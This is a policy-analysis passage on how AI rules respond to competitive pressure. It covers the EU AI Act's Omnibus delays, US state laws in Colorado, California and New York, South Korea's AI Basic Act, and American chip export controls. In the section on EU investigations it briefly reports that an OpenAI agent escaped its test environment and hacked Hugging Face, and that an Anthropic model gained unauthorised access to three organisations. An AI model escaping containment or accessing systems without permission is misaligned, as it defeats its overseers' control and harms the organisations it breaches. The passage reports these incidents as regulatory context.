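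The Act became stricter in one respect. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it offers a system for this purpose, or if users can predictably get such material from its system and it has not taken adequate precautions. People and organisations that use AI break the ban only if they set out to make such material. Agence Europe linked the ban to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

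The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising many systems that national authorities would otherwise have overseen. These include most chatbots whose developer also made the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms.

| Part of the Act | Who bears most of the cost | Exposure to competition | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Sellers of a few harmful systems | Low | Kept and widened |
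| High-risk systems | Foreign and European sellers, and European companies that use AI | High | Delayed and narrowed |
| Transparency | Providers of chatbots and AI-made media | Low | Kept, after a four-month delay in marking for older systems |
| General-purpose models | Mostly American and Chinese developers | Low for European business, high in diplomacy | Kept |

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

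The official reason for the delay is that the preparations, including the technical standards, were late. The Act states its requirements in general terms, and the standards are supposed to make them testable. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, and a standard might specify how to measure accuracy. A company that follows an approved standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without the standards, companies would have had to guess what inspectors would accept.

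Many member states were late too, missing the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act, according to the head of an association of testing companies quoted in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025). Those authorities had to be in place before they could approve the companies that were supposed to check some of the AI systems.

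The European Commission's first plan supports the official explanation. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have started the duties once standards or other support were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. A government worried mainly about preparation would design a delay this way. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so companies get the full delay even if the standards arrive early, and they must comply in December 2027 even if the standards are still not ready.

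But late standards can't explain the rest of the Omnibus. It also narrows the definition of a safety component and relaxes the duty to train staff, and a missing test method is not a reason to do either.

European industry's fear of falling behind explains those changes better. In July 2025 more than 40 heads of European companies, including Airbus, Mistral and the chip equipment maker ASML, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. A Commission spokesman ruled out a pause the next day, but four months later the Commission proposed the delay.

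Politicians also defended the Omnibus as a way to help Europe compete. A Cypriot minister called it a step "towards a more competitive European Union" in *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's statement on the law's adoption. One of Parliament's negotiators wanted to "make it easier to build AI in Europe", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

Yet the Commission expected its proposal to save only €297 million to €433 million in administrative costs, less than €1 for each person in the EU. The estimate is rough because the Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, on the grounds that the changes were technical. If it is close to correct, paperwork alone was not a serious handicap for European industry. Uncertainty about the rules may have cost companies more, or officials may have overestimated the disadvantage, as Swire argued they tend to do.

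The effect of American trade pressure is harder to assess, because European officials would have good reason not to admit it. In August 2025, less than three months before the Commission's proposal, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the proposed delay. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, called the proposal deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech".

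The timing and content of the Omnibus both count against American pressure as the main cause. EU leaders called for simpler rules in October 2024, before Trump won his second election, and did so partly in response to the Draghi report on European competitiveness. The computing threshold for models with systemic risk remains at 10²⁵ calculations, although CCIA had asked for a higher one. Lawmakers also banned a practice for which an American chatbot had become notorious, and gave the Commission more power over large platforms, many of them American. The Omnibus barely changed the rules for general-purpose models, which were the most obvious ones to loosen if the main aim had been to satisfy the American government.

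The unfinished standards probably made some delay likely even without competition from other countries' AI industries. European companies' fears better explain why lawmakers also reduced the duties, and why machine makers and medium-sized firms were among those that gained. American pressure may have added to the urgency. The Omnibus fits the prediction that the EU will make concessions where European companies are the organised losers, but only later changes can test that prediction, because it was made after the Omnibus.

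### Products withheld from Europe

Companies can also put pressure on a market-access rule by withholding their products from the market. The best-known examples, from Apple and Meta in 2024, are not good evidence about the AI Act.

In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, from the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025. Meta also postponed its AI assistant in Europe in June 2024, after Ireland's data protection regulator objected to its plan to train models on users' posts. Meta launched a version in Europe in March 2025.

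Neither the high-risk duties nor the rules for general-purpose models applied when these delays began. The companies may have held back partly because they expected stricter rules, but they cited other laws when explaining the delays. Both products reached Europe within a year, which suggests that the market was too valuable to give up for long.

These cases can't show how common such delays are. Companies rarely announce that they have dropped a planned European launch, and when they do blame regulation, they stand to gain from looser rules. A survey paid for by such companies would have the same weakness. A better test would compare the release dates of many products inside and outside the EU, before and after each part of the Act began to apply, and separate the Act's effects from those of privacy and competition law.

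### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. It can demand information from developers and fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by early October the Commission had sent its first requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

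Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked outside organisations. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which the office judged insufficient.

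On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Commission spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

The research exemption could defeat these cases, because both incidents happened during testing, which some lawyers argue the Act doesn't cover. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, an exemption that helps keep researchers in Europe also leaves some dangerous work outside the Act. OpenAI may have another defence because it disclosed its breach in July, before the Commission could impose fines.

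The Commission has not yet fined either company and may never do so. But it began using its new powers within ten weeks, against two leading American developers, while the American government was objecting to European digital rules. Its use of these powers is better evidence than the rules' unchanged wording that the rules have survived.

### Has the Act spread?

Siegmann and Anderljung expected a de facto Brussels effect for some high-risk systems, including medical devices, software for managing workers and some legal technology. Making a separate version of these products for Europe would be expensive, because developers may have to split the design early on. They thought the effect was less likely for credit scoring and many government systems, because companies already adapt these to each country.

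These forecasts can't be tested properly until the high-risk duties begin. Siegmann and Anderljung also thought that developers of large general-purpose models might follow EU rules worldwide, and there is some early evidence on this. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have voluntarily aligned with parts of the EU's code of practice for such models. When a developer assesses a model's risks for the EU, it usually learns something about the same model it sells in Brazil, but it can still add a safeguard or a label only for European users.

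In July 2026, the Thomson Reuters Foundation published an analysis of 2,973 companies worldwide. Of the companies that cited the AI Act in public documents about how they govern AI, 47% had their headquarters outside the EU. The Foundation called this a visible but not yet broad Brussels effect. The Foundation is the charitable arm of Thomson Reuters, which sells information and software that help companies follow regulations.

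The 47% amounts to about 96 companies, or roughly 3% of the sample. Only 13% of the sample, about 386 companies, had a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53%, or about 205, cited the Act, and 47% of that group were based outside the EU. About a third of these non-EU companies were American.

The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the sampled companies were based outside the EU. If 80% were, about 4% of them would have cited the Act, compared with about 18% of EU companies. The 47% would then mostly show that companies cite the law of the place where they are based.

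Hajdari writes that the non-EU companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but also explains that it binds foreign companies whose systems are used in the EU. Many of the 96 may therefore have cited it because they had to comply. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* separates this direct legal reach from other kinds of Brussels effect. An American company that follows the Act in Germany is obeying the law, and the Act has spread in Bradford's sense only if the company also changes what it does in Texas. The Foundation's data covers what companies disclose, so it can't show whether they changed their products.

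Companies may well treat the EU differently from other markets. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article, predicts that many firms will adopt the Act as their global standard because running separate systems is complex and risky. But it notes that some American firms responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only the services they offered in Europe.

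Developers who share their work publicly rarely mention the Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The search covered more than four million description pages, one million discussions and 73 million records of changes, most of them up to early September 2026. Just over 1,500 of these mentioned the Act.

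The description pages that did mention the Act mostly made claims about compliance or said who was responsible, often the model's user, with little about how anyone had complied. Some said the Act did not apply. A developer can follow a law without mentioning it, and many projects on the site are too small for the Act to matter much. Still, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched a month after the Commission gained the power to impose fines, when a strong effect should have started to show.

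Few governments have copied the Act. Siegmann and Anderljung had thought that other jurisdictions, especially the EU's close trading partners, would probably adopt some EU-inspired rules, and that China was more likely to do so than the United States. Anda Bologa, in an article for the think tank CEPA, found that Peru had passed two AI laws resembling the EU's and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament's session ended. Brazil's Senate approved its bill in late 2024, but industry objections had already weakened some of the rules for high-risk systems.

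Norway is adopting the Act, but it adopts most of the EU's single-market rules anyway. Switzerland, which also trades heavily with the EU, chose narrower changes to its existing laws. Britain, Japan and Singapore also chose lighter approaches.

Bologa gives several reasons for the lack of imitators. The Act combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one law, which makes it hard to copy. It came before international bodies had agreed on an approach, and it makes companies pay for documents and checks before they can sell their products. Many governments expect AI to bring more benefits than risks. They had fewer doubts about the EU's privacy law, which many of them copied.

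Foreign governments may still borrow parts of the Act. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* argues that the law sets out procedures more than fixed standards and leaves much open to later revision. Its influence abroad would then come from regulators learning from one another rather than from companies applying a finished set of rules in other markets. This influence is harder to detect because a government can adopt the idea of a risk assessment without adopting the EU's definition of high risk.

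The delay also means that governments now deciding whether to copy the high-risk rules won't see how they work in practice until 2028 at the earliest. Other countries may have settled on their own rules by then. If Magnuson is right about the pull of common laws, the EU would come under more pressure to move towards those countries' rules. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research institute Funcas, warned that postponing key parts of the Act would weaken the Brussels effect.

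## AI laws in American states and South Korea

Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in May 2024, the same month EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act. The EU later postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI by a year or more. Colorado also postponed its requirements, then replaced them with a narrower law before any company had to comply.

American states are a hard test for unilateral restrictions. A company can move from Denver to Austin without visas or customs checks and keep selling to customers in Colorado. Congress can also preempt (override) state laws, much as EU law overrides the laws of member states. But the states' AI laws are mostly market-access rules, so a developer can't escape them just by moving its offices.

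### Colorado's retreat

The 2024 law covered AI systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or give them a loan. It required developers and the businesses that used their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed the law but worried about its effect on technology companies and about every state having different rules.

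The law was due to take effect in February 2026. In May 2025 Polis and several other leading Democrats asked for a delay, and that August legislators moved the date to 30 June 2026 because they could not agree on a rewrite. In April 2026 a federal judge halted enforcement after Elon Musk's xAI challenged the law, according to Enterprise DNA, a training company. The US Justice Department sided with xAI.

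On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. Companies must still tell people about the technology and keep records, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, developers are now liable only for uses that they intended, marketed or agreed to in a contract.

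Colorado formally repealed its 2024 law, but some of the duties survive in the new one, so the restriction was delayed and then narrowed.

Critics had complained about the old law's broad scope, its uncertainty and its burden on Colorado businesses that used AI, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* adds that many people in the technology industry said companies would avoid doing business in the state. The complaints Byte Back describes came from employers, banks and hospitals that can't easily leave Colorado, while the technology industry's warning was a threat to leave. Legislators faced both at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the change.

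Federal pressure explains the rewrite of Colorado's AI law better than the first delay. When legislators postponed the law in August 2025, the US Senate had just rejected a ban on state AI laws, and President Trump had not yet issued his order against them. By May 2026, the state faced a federal lawsuit. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the new law to scrutiny from the federal government and Governor Polis. The lawsuit probably hurried legislators, but CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that they had been trying to revise the law since 2024.

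Colorado's new law is due to start on 1 January 2027, though xAI's lawsuit could still delay it. The attorney general kept that date in his draft rules of October 2026, but promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026) replied for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that the promise was not binding, and asked for a delay of at least twelve months after the final rules. Even if the start date holds, lenient enforcement may give businesses much of the delay they want.

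### From SB 1047 to SB 53 in California

California's laws concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to test for catastrophic risks, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued developers if a model caused severe harm.

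OpenAI warned that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that leaving would not help, because it applied to any company doing business in the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he objected mainly that the bill singled out models for their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. Studies of existing laws overlook restrictions like this one, which was abandoned before it became law.

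A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report on new models before release. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns. The law omits SB 1047's audits and shutdown requirement. The AI company Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the leading developers were already publishing much of what it requires.

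AI companies could leave California as easily in 2025 as in 2024, but the 2025 bill, SB 53, would cost them less than the 2024 bill. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and this report counts it as a restriction that has been kept, though legislators had dropped the most expensive requirements to pass it.

### Did New York undercut California?

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had a law. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

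Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless its whole text was replaced with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, settled on a version that used much of California's text but kept some of New York's provisions. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the agreed amendments in March 2026.

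| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the most duties | Revenue above $500 million and a model trained with over 10²⁶ calculations | The same |
| Published safety plan and model reports | Required | Required |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| New protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
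| Supervision | Existing state agencies | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Outcome | Kept | Narrowed before it began |

New York roughly matched California's SB 53. Its law is stricter about incidents, repeat violations and supervision, but protects employees less. According to an article in the New York Law Journal (2025), the New York law does not go substantively further than SB 53.

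Industry pressure weakened the act. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes came after that pressure "collided" with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. According to City & State New York (2025), the governor's first proposal was a complete rewrite at the behest of powerful AI developers, and legislative leaders then strengthened it.

Hochul moved the RAISE Act to California's level and no further. If New York had been racing California to the bottom, she could have vetoed the act and advertised the state as a place without frontier rules. Her decision looks much more like Magnuson's race to the middle, in which states copy laws that companies already know. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says closer alignment may make it easier for large developers to comply in both states. A second law adds little work for a developer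 that has already written the same plan for California.

### The federal attempts to stop state laws

The ten-year moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 nearly survived in a shorter form. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect laws on children's safety and musicians' voices, agreed with Senator Ted Cruz on a five-year version. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts that she withdrew her support within a day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

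In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome national policy framework" and criticised Colorado's law by name. It told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) reported in May that the task force existed but that key parts of the plan had stalled. The administration also threatened to withhold federal money and directly pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*.

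An executive order can't overturn a state law, as JD Supra's *What to Expect in AI Regulation in 2026* explains; only Congress or the courts can. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning.

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national AI law. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, they and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for the largest developers. The act's requirements include independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan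 bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Eleven AI bills passed committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The Democrats' victory in November made simple preemption unlikely. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) counted 256 Democratic seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, with a few races undecided. On those figures, Democrats need five Republican senators to reach the 60 votes most bills require. They would need 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate to override a veto, so Trump can probably still block a law he dislikes.

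Commentators disagree about what the president will accept. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) predicts a law in early 2027 with mandatory testing, tougher standards than the FRONTIER Act and narrower preemption. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, presents the threat of a veto as a chance for lighter rules.

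If Hashim is right, Congress might override parts of California's and New York's laws while making the rules for developers stricter, so the loss of those provisions would not loosen the restrictions on AI. Congress did something similar for child labour when it replaced uneven state rules with a national minimum.

### Rival states or Washington?

The race theory is about the influence of rival states, which is hard to find in these cases. Critics of Colorado's law warned that companies would stay away, but the state did not loosen the law to match a particular competitor's offer. New York copied a rival with strict rules. California's veto is the best candidate for such influence, because the state had the most AI companies to lose, but Newsom signed a law one year later that was cheaper for companies to follow.

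The pressure from Washington is much easier to document, since it includes a lawsuit, an executive order and threats to funding. It comes partly from competition between countries. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warned in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation at a time "very critical to the global competitiveness" of American AI. A state may therefore lose its law because federal officials fear competition from China, even if none of its companies would have moved to a less restrictive state.

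The federal order's plan for national legislation would spare state laws on child safety, according to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*. In 2026 Colorado adopted a chatbot safety law while dropping impact assessments from its main AI law. These decisions fit the prediction that rules against harms voters easily recognise will last longer than paperwork requirements.

### Products withheld from a state

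Companies have withheld AI products because of older state laws. In 2018 Google launched an app feature that matched users' selfies with faces in paintings, but left out Illinois and Texas, which restrict the collection of facial data. Sony did not sell Aibo, a robot dog that recognises faces, in Illinois. In 2022 Meta switched off some face filters and avatars in Illinois and Texas.

Illinois has kept its biometric privacy law since 2008. In 2024, the state reduced the damages companies could owe, after a court ruled that each scan of a worker's fingerprint could count as a separate violation. The change had more to do with employers facing enormous claims than with customers who had lost access to a selfie feature.

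Warnings that companies would avoid Colorado because of its 2024 AI law were never tested. The law never took effect, so no company had to choose between complying and withdrawing, though xAI sued over it. California's SB 53 will provide better evidence because it is already in force.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

Unlike an American state, South Korea has no federal government above it, but its market is smaller than the EU's and it wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 with 260 votes in favour, according to Seoulz's *Korea Leads Global AI Governance With Landmark Basic Act* (2026). The act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026.

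*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) explains that the South Korean law regulates three kinds of AI. "High-impact" systems, in areas such as healthcare and nuclear safety, must have human oversight. Companies must label products that use generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Developers of the most powerful models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, must manage safety risks. Large foreign providers may also have to appoint a representative in South Korea.

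South Korea's fines are small, reaching 30 million won (about $20,000) according to the news site AlgeriaTech, while the EU can fine companies tens of millions of euros. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that companies risk fines for failing to appoint a representative, refusing inspections or disobeying a corrective order. For many of the act's other duties, a company would therefore usually get a chance to fix a violation before being fined.

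Even these fines are on hold for at least a year. The ministry in charge says it follows a "minimum regulation" approach. AlgeriaTech stresses that officials can still investigate companies and suspend dangerous services. But the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, reports that the ministry is generally deferring investigations too, except after serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations.

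Fear of falling behind shaped South Korea's AI act from the beginning. The act both regulates AI and sets up bodies to promote the industry, and Chambers and Partners' *Doing Business In* (2026) reports that the ministry puts industrial growth ahead of punishing companies. Ynet's *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026) says start-ups still complained that the wording was vague and that compliance could hold them back. The ministry planned a task force to consider revisions from February 2026, a month after the act took effect.

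South Korea responded to competitive pressure mainly by writing a mild law and enforcing it gently, whereas the EU wrote a demanding law and postponed part of it. South Korea has kept its act but delayed the fines. The grace period could end on 22 January 2027, but the ministry said it would last "at least" a year, so it can extend the delay without a change to the law by the National Assembly.

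## American export controls on AI chips

American controls on AI chips are an export ban, the kind of restriction that should be most exposed to competition. The AI laws of the EU, the American states and South Korea, by contrast, bind foreign sellers as well as domestic ones. The US government tightened the chip controls several times after October 2022, loosened them in 2025 and early 2026, and tightened them again in November 2026. It still won't let China buy the best American chips, but it may now license a chip it would have refused two years ago.

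### What the controls cover

An AI chip performs huge numbers of simple calculations at once. A developer needs thousands of them to train a large model, and more to run it for users. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export agency, began requiring a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and it refused nearly all applications. The rule also covered supercomputers and the tools for making advanced chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). If the bureau had restricted only the chips, Chinese factories could have bought those tools and supplied a home market without American competitors.

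The bureau scores a chip by multiplying its operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, sells the H200, which does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and so scores about 15,800. The 2022 limit was 4,800, but it applied only to chips that also exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the chip-to-chip connections in the versions it made for China.

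A year later the bureau changed the limits to catch those versions. It also required companies to notify it before exporting certain chips just below the limit, and it exempted chips for consumer products, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Nvidia responded with the H20, which was legal to sell. The H20 calculates much more slowly than Nvidia's best chips but reads its memory very fast. A chip must read a model's weights (the numbers set by training) from memory every time the model produces a word. The H20 was therefore weak for training models but good for running them.

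### Why chips are easier to control than software

Unlike encryption software, which needed only a programmer and a telephone line, an advanced AI chip needs one of the world's most complicated factories. A few companies control the essential steps. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the best AI chips. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. Two South Korean companies and one American company make most of the fast memory these chips use.

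The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own limits on chipmaking tools in 2023. The United States also claims authority over some foreign goods made with American technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended that claim to more chipmaking tools. American officials never had this much influence over foreign encryption, because programmers in Dublin or Bonn could write it without American equipment.

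### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell, and reported that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth that quarter. Nvidia had made about $17 billion in revenue from China in its previous financial year, 13% of its total.

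Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the controls had failed because they gave Chinese rivals a protected market. In July the administration agreed to license the H20, and in August President Trump said Nvidia would pay the government 15% of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

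Beijing then urged Chinese firms to avoid the H20, and its internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over alleged security flaws, which the company denied. The ban had cost Nvidia billions of dollars, but after it ended the company recovered almost none of the business, selling only about $50 million worth of H20s from August to October.

### Permission for the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the H20's total processing performance, the measure of computing power used in the export rules. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have since 15 January 2026 decided case by case on chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500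 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls within both limits, unlike Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

The exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay any American order or take up factory capacity that American customers need. It may send China at most half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must keep unauthorised users from renting the chips remotely.

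Jensen Huang's lobbying, the government's share of the sales revenue and the hope of keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology explain the decision to allow H200 exports better than foreign availability does. No Chinese company could match the H200 in quality and quantity. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversaw the Bureau of Industry and Security, had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

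### The rules in December 2026

Chinese companies can use American chips without importing them, by renting computing power abroad. In November 2026 the bureau restricted this too. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

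The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Lutnick had judged these countries to carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on. None of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists affects the policy on the H200.

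The United States has dropped one broader restriction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the last days of the Biden administration, would have required licences for AI chips worldwide and controlled the weights of some American models. Industry and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework. The November rule formally repealed most of it. The United States thus gave up controls on friendly countries much more readily than controls on China.

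The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen such a thing. Responsibility for export controls on encryption had moved in the opposite direction, to the Commerce Department, before those rules loosened.

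### What Nvidia has lost

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of it. The company forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

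In 2025 Huang predicted that China's market for AI chips would soon be worth about $50 billion a year. That is roughly a tenth of what Nvidia now earns in a year, and Nvidia would have to share it with Chinese companies. Nvidia's loss from the controls is probably smaller still while chips are scarce, because it can sell elsewhere the chips it can't sell in China. If demand elsewhere falls, the Chinese market will matter more to Nvidia and pressure to loosen the controls will grow.

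### How good and how plentiful are Chinese chips?

In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some outside estimates were several times higher, partly because Huawei had obtained a large stock of parts that TSMC had made for an intermediary. Those parts leaked through the controls, so they aren't evidence that China can do without foreign factories.

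By September 2026 Huawei was doing much better. Its executive Eric Xu said that its Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China, though the company conceded that figures for Nvidia's share were hard to collect (ServerNews, a Russian trade report, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Huawei will offer its next chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027 and is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt (The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026). It brought the chip's training version forward by nine months but admitted that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

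The quality gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's AI chips is still wide. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910C runs language models at 60% to 70% of the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. For one kind of low-precision calculation, it is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300. Huawei partly compensates by linking very large numbers of chips, but this uses more electricity and more of its scarce factory capacity. The performance figures are a trade website's estimates, and nobody outside the companies has published a full comparison.

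The surge in Hart's title refers to Biren, a smaller Chinese company whose revenue rose almost 2,000% to $183.9 million in the first half of 2026. Nvidia's data-centre business brings in that much revenue in under four hours.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, maintained for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had never acknowledged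 the smuggling before.

Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing that Nvidia had not knowingly broken the export rules. Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. Nvidia is investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates smuggled chips to China. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof, though Megaspeed had blocked some inspections. The Justice Department is also investigating, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

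Smuggling weakens the controls, but it is also evidence that Chinese chips haven't made them pointless. Buyers wouldn't pay smugglers and risk losing their supply if they could get equally good chips at home.

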